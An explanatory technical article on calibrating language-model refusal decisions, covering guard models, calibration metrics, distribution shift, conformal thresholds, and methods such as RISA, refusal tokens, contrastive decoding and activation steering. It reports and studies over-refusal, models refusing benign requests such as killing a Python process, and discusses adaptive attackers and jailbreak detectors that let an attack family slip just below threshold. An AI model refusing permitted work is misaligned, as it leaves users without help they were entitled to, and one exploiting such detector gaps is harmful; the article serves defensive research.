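# Post-hoc calibration of refusal decisions under distribution shift and adaptive attack

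## What is being calibrated when a model refuses?

A large language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that answers requests written in ordinary language. The companies that offer these models want them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence, and answer the rest. Training mostly achieves this, and developers often correct the remaining errors through post-hoc calibration, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged. They rescale a score, move a cut-off, or steer the model while it writes. The developer fits the correction to one collection of labelled prompts, the calibration set. Afterwards, users send new prompts, the developer updates the model, and some people try to get past the refusal.

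A user whose program has hung asks how to kill a Python process, and someone else asks how to kill a person. Both requests contain the word "kill", which a crude filter would look for, but a sensible assistant answers the first and refuses the second. Refusing the first is over-refusal, and answering the second is under-refusal.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) tests this contrast with 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as few words as possible. With its original system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. The weights were the same both times, so a good deal of refusal behaviour can evidently be changed after training.

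Moving the refusal threshold trades one kind of error for another. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 3.9% of the safe prompts, wholly or in part, but it refused only 81.3% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused 90.85% of the unsafe prompts, but it also refused far more of the safe ones. The paper's breakdown by prompt type puts that figure at 27.4%, while its text puts it at 57.2%.

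Models also decline to answer when they do not know the answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gives "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as typical wordings. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call this epistemic abstention and show that it is distinct from safety refusal inside the model, although tampering with one can disturb the other. Only safety refusals are at issue here. They are right or wrong according to somebody's policy on what the model should answer, whereas abstentions are judged by what the model knows.

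### Where the refusal score comes from

Often the model itself writes the refusal, and its refusal score is then the probability that its reply to a given prompt is a refusal. A tester can estimate this by sending the same prompt many times. The score is an idealisation because a model composes its reply word by word and may refuse only in part. Some of Llama 2's partial refusals opened with a lecture and then answered the question.

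Many systems add a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how such a verdict becomes a number. The guard is itself a language model, and it assigns a raw score, or logit, to each word it might write next. Take the logits of the two label words and normalise them:

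p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the refusal score is 0.73.

Another option, which needs less compute, is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the final-layer activations h at the end of the prompt and computes their weighted sum plus a bias, z = w·h + b, where the weights w are learned. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1.

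In each case the score rises with the evidence that a request calls for refusal, and the system refuses when the score reaches a threshold t. The guard's score of 0.73 leads to a refusal if t is 0.5 and an answer if t is 0.8. Some systems use more than one threshold. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, Chang and colleagues replace an answer with a refusal when the probe score is 0.63 or more, have the model try again after a refusal when the score is 0.39 or less, and keep the first reply when the score is in between.

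It matters which component a developer corrects. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave its separate cybersecurity classifiers a "wider safety margin" and accepted that they would block some benign uses. Recalibrating the model's own refusals would not help users whose requests those classifiers block.

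### Ranking, probability and operating point

One common measure of a refusal score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring scores that lie between 0 and 1 does not change it, and computing it does not require choosing a threshold.

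Whether a score is truthful as a probability is a different matter. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the ideal simply: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence (conf) and actual accuracy (acc), and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

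ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a guard model classifies 100 prompts. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 but its accuracy is 0.80 (48 correct), a gap of 0.15. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.65 (26 correct), a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability that a prompt is harmful and its true label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign). Lower is better. Like ECE, it penalises miscalibrated probabilities, but it also penalises failure to separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

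These measures can diverge widely. Suppose one prompt in ten is harmful. Guard A gives every prompt a score of 0.1. Its ECE is 0 because that score matches the overall rate of harmful prompts, but it can't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.09. Guard B gives every harmful prompt 0.9 and every benign prompt 0.1. Its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score is 0.01, but its ECE is 0.1 because it is always right with a confidence of only 0.9. If the refusal threshold is 0.95, neither guard refuses any prompts.

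Real guard models can also classify well but be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards. It had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct) but an ECE of 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, but that their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of its own guard model.

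At a threshold of 0.95, guards A and B have the same operating point, the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates that the threshold produces. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the system flags or refuses, and the true-positive rate is the same share for harmful prompts. A high AUROC guarantees little about this pair. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. Against one family of published attack prompts, a detector on Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of those prompts with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate.

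The attack prompts' scores clustered just below the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly would have caught every prompt in the family and raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. The scores might have clustered because those prompts all carried the same underlying request, but the detector still caught only 11.2% when Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 prompts, each with a different request.

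Nobody outside the company sees the score. Users experience the operating point as answers and refusals, and how often they are refused depends on what they ask. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards handed flagged requests to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article of June 2026, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist and an accountant could therefore reasonably have disagreed about whether the product refused too often.

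### How conditions change after calibration

A threshold chosen on last month's prompts works next month if next month's prompts are similar. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) identifies this similarity as the assumption that deployed safety classifiers rely on. The assumption can fail in several ways, with different consequences. Below, x is a prompt, y is its correct label, p is the distribution at calibration, and q is the distribution afterwards.

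Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). Suppose an operator calibrates on questions from the general public and then sells the assistant to system administrators. Questions about killing processes, once rare, become common. The right decision on each is still to answer, but if the guard tends to flag the word "killing", the false-positive rate rises. Tehabsim and colleagues measured a change of this sort. They set one detector's thresholds to a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions, and on real users' prompts the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

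Label shift changes the proportion of harmful prompts but not the distribution of prompts within each class, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray. A chatbot would face label shift if requests like "How can I rob a casino?" rose from 1 in 100 prompts to 10 in 100 with no change in wording. Lipton and colleagues prove that label shift does not change a fixed classifier's error rates within each class, so the operating point stays the same.

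The probability that a refused prompt is harmful changes with the share of harmful prompts. If a system has a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%, and 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, it rightly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 495. If 1,000 are harmful, it rightly refuses 900 and wrongly refuses 450. The score also becomes miscalibrated, because a prompt that deserved a probability of 0.5 before the change deserves about 0.92 after it.

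A change of policy alters the correct labels. Statisticians call this concept shift and write it as q(x, y) = p(x) q(y|x). For example, "What is LSD?" is one of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, but an operator who launches a version for young children may decide that it should decline questions about drugs. The prompt then has the opposite correct label, even if users send it just as often. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind and argues that any remedy has to involve further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples. That seems right for refusals, because unlabelled traffic doesn't reveal a change in the operator's policy.

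Updating the model can also change the scores, even if the prompts and the policy stay the same. Chang and colleagues calibrate separately for every model they test, and the resulting thresholds differ. A probe score of 0.5 is inconclusive on Qwen2.5-3B but is grounds for overturning a refusal on Qwen3-4B, where the lower threshold is 0.57.

### Static attacks and adaptive attackers

Unlike in the cases above, an attacker picks prompts in order to beat the threshold. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts written without regard to the defence under test, typically ones that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or can query it, and revises the attack in response. Tehabsim and colleagues state that they used only static attacks. Their low detection rates are more worrying because the attackers had not yet tried to evade the detector.

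*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can observe everything it computes. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, and sees either the output with its scores or the output alone. Access to scores makes a large difference when refusal depends on a threshold, because the attacker can tell whether a revision came closer to getting through. The paper also assumes that the attacker has plenty of computing power, on the grounds that a defence should not be called secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of targets for which the attacker gets the unwanted output. Counting by targets is harsher on the defender, because one success in many attempts is enough.

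Adaptive attacks also undermine the statistical guarantees that come with some thresholds. These guarantees typically assume exchangeability, meaning that calibration and deployment examples could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Adaptive attacks violate this assumption because attackers write their prompts after studying the threshold, while the calibration prompts were written before it existed.

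### When has a correction survived?

Freeze the correction as the developer fitted it, with the same rescaling and the same threshold. Let the conditions change, label a fresh sample under whatever policy is now in force, and measure again. The correction has survived if

false-positive rate ≤ α and true-positive rate ≥ β

where α and β are limits that the operator fixed beforehand. Both have to hold, since a system that refuses everything satisfies the second one perfectly. They also have to hold for each kind of prompt the operator cares about, because an average over a dozen attack families can look healthy while one family gets through untouched. Some allowance for chance is fair. For a threshold set at 5% on 200 benign prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a rate of up to about 9% could be luck.

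The true-positive rate on a fixed sample is not very informative against an adaptive attacker, so an upper limit on the attack success rate, at a stated level of access and budget, replaces it. The limit on false positives still applies and is measured on ordinary users. If any downstream step treats the score as a probability, for instance to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, the operator also needs a limit on ECE. These limits can fail even when AUROC is unchanged, as they did for the detector that caught 11.4% of an attack family.

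If the operator has to refit the threshold after the change, the original correction did not remain valid. The refitting procedure may still be useful, but its evaluation should include the new labels it needed and the wrong decisions the system made before the refit.

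## How can a refusal score be corrected without retraining?

Several common corrections to a refusal score come down to multiplying by one number and adding another. They work on the log-odds z, the logarithm of p(unsafe)/p(safe). For a guard model, z is the logit of the "unsafe" label minus the logit of the "safe" label. The guard with logits of 2 and 1 therefore has z = 1, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that back into its score of 0.73. The corrected score q is

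q = σ(a·z + b)

The slope a spreads the scores out or squeezes them together. The shift b moves all of them towards refusal or away from it.

### Rescaling with labelled prompts

Platt scaling learns both numbers from labelled prompts. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the developer freezes the network, runs it on held-out examples, and picks the a and b that minimise the negative log-likelihood:

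L = −Σ [y·log q + (1 − y)·log(1 − q)]

Here y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A harmful prompt with q = 0.4 adds 0.92 to L, and one with q = 0.01 adds 4.61. If many of a guard's wrong verdicts have scores close to 0 or 1, the fitted slope will usually be below 1, which moves the scores towards the middle.

Temperature scaling fits only the slope, written as 1/T, and leaves the shift at zero, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats it as a special case of Platt scaling. With T = 2, the score of 0.73 drops to 0.62, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.88. Changing the temperature never moves a score across 0.5, so the more likely label stays the same.

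One parameter is often enough to correct a score. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and finding T takes a fraction of a second. A version with a full matrix of about 10,000 weights overfitted the calibration data and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Labelled sets for refusal can be as small as a few hundred prompts, which is a good reason to use only one or two parameters. Guo and colleagues also state that they assume the calibration and test examples come from the same distribution, which matters a lot here.

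Rescaling does much less for the refusals themselves than for the probabilities. As long as a is positive, the prompts keep their order, so AUROC stays the same and so does the menu of operating points. Refusing when q ≥ t is the same as refusing when

z ≥ (log(t/(1 − t)) − b) / a

With T = 2, a threshold of 0.8 on the corrected score selects the same prompts as a threshold of 0.94 on the original score. Rescaling the score therefore changes no decisions if the developer moves the threshold to match. It changes refusals only when the threshold stays fixed, for instance because the operator wants to refuse whenever the probability of harm is at least 80%.

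### Corrections that need no labels

Labelled prompts are not always available, and two methods estimate the shift b without them. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed OpenAI's GPT-3 two film reviews with their sentiment labels and then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". The model should have been indifferent, but it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets on the empty input. With two labels, and after the probabilities are made to sum to 1, this is a subtraction in log-odds:

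q = σ(z − z_blank)

Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from statistical calibration, which aims to match confidence to accuracy. The bias they found was mostly a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. For one prompt, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 alone would have made GPT-3 94% accurate.

For a guard model, the blank input could be a single space. When Liu and colleagues tried this, Meta's Llama-Guard rated the space 75.5% safe. Its z_blank is then −1.13, and the correction raises a refusal score of 0.40 to 0.67. WildGuard rated the space 99.5% safe, so any prompt that originally scored above 0.005 would score above 0.5 after correction.

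That second case makes the method look doubtful for refusals. An empty film review is neither positive nor negative, so 50/50 is a sensible target. But an empty message to a chatbot is harmless, so a guard is right to label it safe. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count these verdicts as bias.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes another way blank inputs can mislead. One of its tasks asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and the model leans towards "yes". On that task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

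Their alternative uses real inputs. Batch calibration takes M unlabelled prompts, averages their scores, and subtracts the average:

q = σ(z − z̄), where z̄ = (1/M)·Σ zᵢ

The operator can update z̄ as a running average as prompts arrive, and about ten prompts were enough for a good estimate. PaLM 2-S's average accuracy across 13 language tasks rose from 66.2% to 74.4%.

Refusals are a harder case because harmful prompts may be rare. Suppose z averages −3 for benign prompts and +3 for harmful ones. If half the batch is harmful, z̄ is 0 and the cut-off falls between the two groups. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, z̄ is −2.94, so the cut-off falls in the middle of the benign prompts and the system refuses roughly half of them. Liu and colleagues suspect that such imbalances explain why batch calibration often did poorly on guard models. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that multiplies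 z̄ by a strength chosen on labelled examples, but an operator who has labels can just as well use them to choose the shift directly.

| Correction | Slope a | Shift b | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | fitted | fitted | labelled prompts |
| Temperature scaling | 1/T, fitted | 0 | labelled prompts |
| Contextual calibration | 1 | −z of a blank input | a blank input |
| Batch calibration | 1 | −average z of a batch | unlabelled prompts |

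### Thresholds from the ranks of benign scores

None of these four corrections guarantees a particular false-positive rate. To get that guarantee, the developer can leave the score unchanged and use the benign prompts' scores to set the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes this method, a form of split conformal prediction. "Split" means that the calibration prompts are separate from the classifier's training prompts, on which its scores would look too good.

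Collect n benign prompts, score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-positive rate α, compute

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and put the threshold just above the k-th lowest score. With 99 benign prompts and α = 5%, k is 95.

The proof takes only a few lines in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026). Add one new benign prompt to the 99. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The system refuses it only if it lands in places 96 to 100, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, when no scores tie,

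α − 1/(n + 1) ≤ P(refusal | benign) ≤ α

The upper limit holds for any sample size, even when scores are tied, but a very small sample can make it useless. With ten benign prompts and α = 5%, k is 11. There is no eleventh score, so the only threshold guaranteed to respect the limit is one that refuses nothing. Avoiding this at this level requires at least 19 benign prompts.

The limit holds even if the score is worthless. A guard that assigned scores at random would still refuse at most 5% of benign prompts, but it would catch only about 5% of harmful ones. The quality of the score determines how many harmful prompts the guard catches at a given limit. Angelopoulos and Bates applied the method to a classifier of toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. At a limit of 10% on wrongly flagged comments, the classifier caught 70% of the toxic ones.

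The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new prompt is indistinguishable from the calibration prompts before scoring. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the new point as having "no special status" among the old ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that exchangeability is weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution, but it is still a strong assumption for a chatbot. If the calibration prompts come from a benchmark and the new prompt comes from a customer, the new prompt does have a special status, and the proof no longer applies. Weighted versions of the method can restore the guarantee for some known shifts.

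Even with exchangeability, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one. For continuous scores, the true false-positive rate with one particular set varies according to a beta distribution:

false-positive rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and these brackets mean rounding down. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. At a nominal rate of 10%, that usually keeps the true rate between 8% and 12%.

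The 5% limit also applies only to the average across all kinds of benign prompt. If 4% of benign prompts are nurses' questions about drug doses, a system could refuse every one of them and still meet the limit. The developer can set a separate threshold for each group, but then needs enough labelled prompts from each one.

### RISA: a probe, Platt scaling and two thresholds

RISA, short for Response Inspection and Selective Actions, puts most of these pieces together. Chang and colleagues let the model write its reply first and then use the refusal score to decide whether to interfere. They prepare it separately for each model:

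1. They train the probe on 1,188 prompts, of which 588 are harmful and 600 are benign but touch on sensitive subjects.
2. They fit Platt scaling on 175 further prompts.
3. On the same 175 prompts they set a distance gate, which switches the probe off for prompts unlike its training data.
4. They score another 175 prompts, 100 harmful and 75 benign, and derive two thresholds from them.

The Platt step computes the score as 1/(1 + exp(γz + β)), so the fitted γ must be negative for the score to rise with the evidence of harm. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) uses the same sign convention.

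For the gate, they take each of the d coordinates of the activation h and compute its mean μ and its spread s over the training prompts. The distance of a new prompt is

D = (1/d)·Σⱼ ((hⱼ − μⱼ)/sⱼ)²

The cut-off is the 99th percentile of D on the 175 prompts. If a new prompt lies beyond it, RISA ignores the probe.

A set of hand-written rules also runs before the probe. A prompt that matches a benign pattern gets a fixed score of 0.05, and one that matches a harmful pattern gets 0.95. These fixed scores do not go through Platt scaling. The rules matched 31% of the prompts in one harmful test set and 2% in another, so the probe scores most prompts.

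Each threshold allows an error level of 5% in its own tail. The allow threshold sits just below one of the lowest harmful scores, at rank ⌊0.05 × 101⌋ = 5 from the bottom. The refusal threshold sits just above one of the highest benign scores, at rank ⌊0.05 × 76⌋ = 3 from the top. Counting places as before gives

P(score ≤ allow threshold | harmful) ≤ 5/101 ≈ 4.95%

P(score ≥ refusal threshold | benign) ≤ 3/76 ≈ 3.95%

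These figures are nominal because prompts that the gate excludes are not counted. They are also averages over possible calibration sets, and 75 prompts is far fewer than 1,000. Assuming no ties, the beta formula implies that 95% of the time, the true benign rate for a single set would fall between about 0.8% and 9.3%, and the true harmful rate between about 1.6% and 9.9%.

If the probe separates the classes very well, the two thresholds can come out in the wrong order, with the lowest harmful scores above the highest benign ones. RISA then swaps the thresholds. The bounds still hold because the swap narrows the range of scores for intervention on both sides.

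Once the thresholds are set, RISA changes the model's first reply only when the score contradicts it. If the model answered a prompt it should have refused, RISA replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If the model refused wrongly, RISA asks it to try again with added safety guidance. RISA keeps the first reply in every other case, including for prompts beyond the gate that match no rule.

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "How do I blow up a balloon?" If this prompt scored 0.1, RISA would leave the reply alone if the model had explained how to inflate a balloon, and would have the model try again if it had refused. Chang and colleagues argue that methods which intervene on every prompt can spoil correct replies, and they show one such method turning a good answer to the balloon question into a refusal.

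### What RISA changed on three small models

The tests covered three models with three to four billion parameters each, on 800 prompts. HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer each supplied 200 harmful prompts. OR-Bench supplied 200 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and XSTest supplied 100 of each kind. Another language model judged which replies were refusals. The table gives the share of prompts refused before and after RISA.

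| Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.93 |
| HarmBench, harmful | 0.68 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.77 → 0.95 |
| Do-Not-Answer, harmful | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.92 |
| OR-Bench, benign | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.55 → 0.46 |
| XSTest, benign | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.07 → 0.13 |

RISA increased correct refusals in all nine harmful settings, by 0.12 to 0.44, and beat the methods it was compared with in each. Over-refusal fell in two of the six benign settings and rose in the other four. Of these six changes, only the decrease for Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench and the increase for Llama-3.2-3B on XSTest were statistically significant.

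RISA's biggest gain, on Do-Not-Answer, is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-3B at first refused only half of the prompts, but two safety judges found unsafe content in just 3% of its replies, so most of the answers that RISA turned into refusals were already harmless by the judges' standards. The result on HarmBench is more convincing, because the same model's rate of unsafe replies fell from 29% to 2%.

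The rules contributed to the over-refusal, matching five of the 100 benign *XSTest* prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal rose from 4% to 9% with either the rules or the probe alone, and to 14% with both. On harmful prompts, leaving the rules out made a difference in only one of the nine settings, so a developer could reasonably drop the rules.

RISA had little effect on answers to ordinary questions. It changed none of the models' answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. On 3,153 science and technology questions, it replaced 47 of Qwen2.5-3B's answers with refusals, which lowered that model's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and it replaced five or fewer answers from each of the other two models.

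Qwen3-4B refuses 55% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench by itself and still refuses 46% with RISA. This is consistent with the nominal bound of 3.95%, which limits only how often a benign prompt's score reaches the refusal threshold, and so how many new refusals RISA adds. To lower the overall rate, RISA has to undo refusals the model already makes, and the bound does not guarantee how many it will undo.

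### Why undoing a refusal is harder than enforcing one

To enforce a refusal, RISA discards the model's answer and sends a fixed text. Chang and colleagues checked that this text counts as a refusal, so the replacement works every time RISA chooses it. The only thing that can go wrong is the choice. If q_under is the probability that RISA chooses to step in when the model has wrongly answered, the probability of correcting the error is

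p_under = q_under

There is no fixed text that answers every benign question. To undo a refusal, RISA has to go back to the model that refused, with the same weights, and the model may refuse again. If q_over is the probability that RISA asks for another try after a wrong refusal, and ρ is the probability that the new reply is an answer, then

p_over = ρ · q_over

Even a perfect score, with q_over = 1, corrects only the fraction ρ.

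For Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench, ρ seems to have been low. The model first refused 107 of the 200 benign prompts, and RISA correctly triggered a second try on 84 of them, so q_over was 0.79. In a run where second tries were the only action used, over-refusal fell from 0.55 to 0.45, or about 20 prompts, so roughly three in four second tries must have ended in another refusal. A better probe or threshold could at most have recovered the 23 prompts that RISA missed, and many of those would presumably have been refused again too. The second tries also added about 10% to the average response time in the paper's timing test.

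The same dependence on the model gives some protection when RISA makes the opposite error. If a harmful prompt scores low and RISA questions a correct refusal, the model can refuse again. Such errors were rare, occurring on at most three of the 200 HarmBench prompts for any model.

### Who the design is meant to handle

In the threat model, a deployer controls the serving system, and a user submits a prompt, which may be harmful, and receives a reply. The user does not use refusals to revise the prompt. Chang and colleagues report an attack success rate of at most 7% in each harmful setting, but they measured it on fixed benchmark prompts, so the result covers only static attacks.

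The distance gate follows the same approach. When a prompt is unlike anything in the training data and matches no rule, RISA leaves the first reply in place, even if the model has just answered a harmful request. This caution is sensible for ordinary users, whose unusual prompts are mostly innocent. The gate excluded 4% to 9% of the benign *XSTest* prompts and at most 3% of the prompts in any harmful set. However, unfamiliar harmful prompts get only the protection that the model had before RISA.

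## How can refusals be shifted while the model is generating?

RISA waits for a complete reply before deciding whether to step in. Other corrections act while the model is still writing. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It picks each token using probabilities, which it gets by normalising the logits of its whole vocabulary (an operation called softmax), as a guard model does with its two labels. A reply that opens with "Sorry" is usually a refusal, so a developer can change many decisions by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens, or the internal activations that produce them.

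### A token for refusing

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B on conversations in which every reply starts with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The model learns to write the right token first and then to continue in kind. The refusal score of a prompt x is the probability of the refusal token in first place, and the system writes that token when

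P(refusal token | x) > t

The developer can change t at any time without retraining. But this counts as post-hoc calibration only after someone has trained the model with the tokens. Here, that training used about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 benign examples that resemble requests the model should refuse.

Training with the tokens reduced wrongful refusals even before anyone set a threshold. On 379 benign test prompts of that borderline kind, the model wrongly refused 18.2% when trained without the tokens and 13.3% when trained with them. Setting t to 0.1 raised wrongful refusals to 22.8% and also raised correct refusals in all five categories of the test.

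Separate tokens for the five categories gave finer control. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for two categories that the model refused too rarely. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. However, they chose these thresholds on the test prompts rather than on a separate calibration set. Neither category concerned safety; one covers requests that treat the model as a person, and the other covers questions with no definite answer. The model already refused 99.2% of the safety prompts, which left almost nothing to improve.

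The model's reply also doesn't always follow its opening token. A judge model labeled 75 of 1,371 replies as mismatched. In a second experiment, on questions about dated events, no threshold brought the false-positive rate below about 35%, because the model sometimes refused without the token.

### Comparing the model with and without a safety prompt

Contrastive decoding needs no training. *Self-CD*, the version in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), runs the model twice at each step, once with a system prompt that stresses safety and once without. The tokens that gain most from the safety prompt are mainly the ones that begin refusals, so Self-CD subtracts the gain:

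new scores = original scores − α · (scores with safety prompt − scores without it)

The developer only has to choose the weight α. But Self-CD applies the same subtraction when the prompt is harmful and refusing is correct.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, try to fix this with AdaCD, which can add as well as subtract. Their system prompt orders the model to refuse everything. Write f₁ and P₁ for the logits and probabilities with that prompt, and f₀ and P₀ for those without it:

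Δ = softmax(f₁ − f₀)

P_new = P₁ + α·Δ if the two runs agree, and P₁ − α·Δ if they do not

The runs agree if P₁ and P₀ have the same top token and P₀ gives it at least 0.9 times the probability that P₁ does. The reasoning is that a model that would refuse just as confidently without being told to has probably met a harmful prompt. Qi and colleagues set α to 4.5 and correct only the first ten tokens.

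One of the paper's examples is "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. Qwen3-8B initially gave a probability of 60.8% to "I", the start of its refusal, and 0.87% to "Kill". The subtraction raised the probability of "Kill" to 90.3%, and the model explained how to play.

Across three models with eight or nine billion parameters, AdaCD lowered the average refusal rate on benign prompts from 29.5% to 19.2%. The paper's abstract gives this as a 10.35% reduction, meaning percentage points. Refusals of harmful prompts stayed at about 99.5%. When Qi and colleagues reran Self-CD on the same models, it lowered benign refusals almost as much, to 21.7%, but refusals of harmful prompts fell to 93.1%. Self-CD also doubled the time per token, while AdaCD added 2% to 5%.

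However, the harmful prompts were easy, since the uncorrected models already refused more than 99% of them. The test therefore shows that AdaCD preserves obvious refusals but gives little evidence about harder cases.

### Moving the activations

Activation steering changes the activations h inside the model. Most versions first need a direction d. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), as Chang and colleagues describe it, the developer averages the differences in activations between positive and negative examples. With d scaled to length 1, the two basic operations are

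adding: h′ = h + α·d

removing: h′ = h − (h·d)·d

If the direction d points towards refusal, adding it should produce more refusals and removing it should produce fewer. The developer has to fit d, choose the layers and, for addition, choose the strength α.

Steering along a fixed direction pushes every prompt the same way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along them led to the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. In that respect, steering along a fixed direction is much like moving a threshold.

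Yuan and colleagues found the same trade-off with another kind of steering, which reduces the model's attention to words that trigger refusals. With this steering, Llama 2 13B answered 96.4% of safe prompts, up from 86.8%, but also 44.0% of unsafe prompts, up from 28.5%. When a model rephrased the prompt first instead, Llama 2 13B answered more safe prompts (97.5%) and fewer unsafe ones (32.0%) than with steering.

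Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, let the push depend on where the activations already are. For each layer they train a small network E that assigns an "energy" to h. The energy should be low when the model is answering a benign prompt or refusing a harmful one, and high when it is doing the reverse. For a good state h⁺ and a set of bad states h⁻ᵢ, training minimises

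L = −log [ e^(−E(h⁺)/τ) / (e^(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(−E(h⁻ᵢ)/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant that sharpens the contrast. While the model generates, each step moves the activations downhill:

h′ = h − η·∇E(h)

The gradient ∇E points in the direction the energy rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Where the energy is nearly flat, h barely moves, which is meant to leave ordinary conversations largely unchanged. Accuracy on general knowledge questions stayed the same on all five models in the main comparison.

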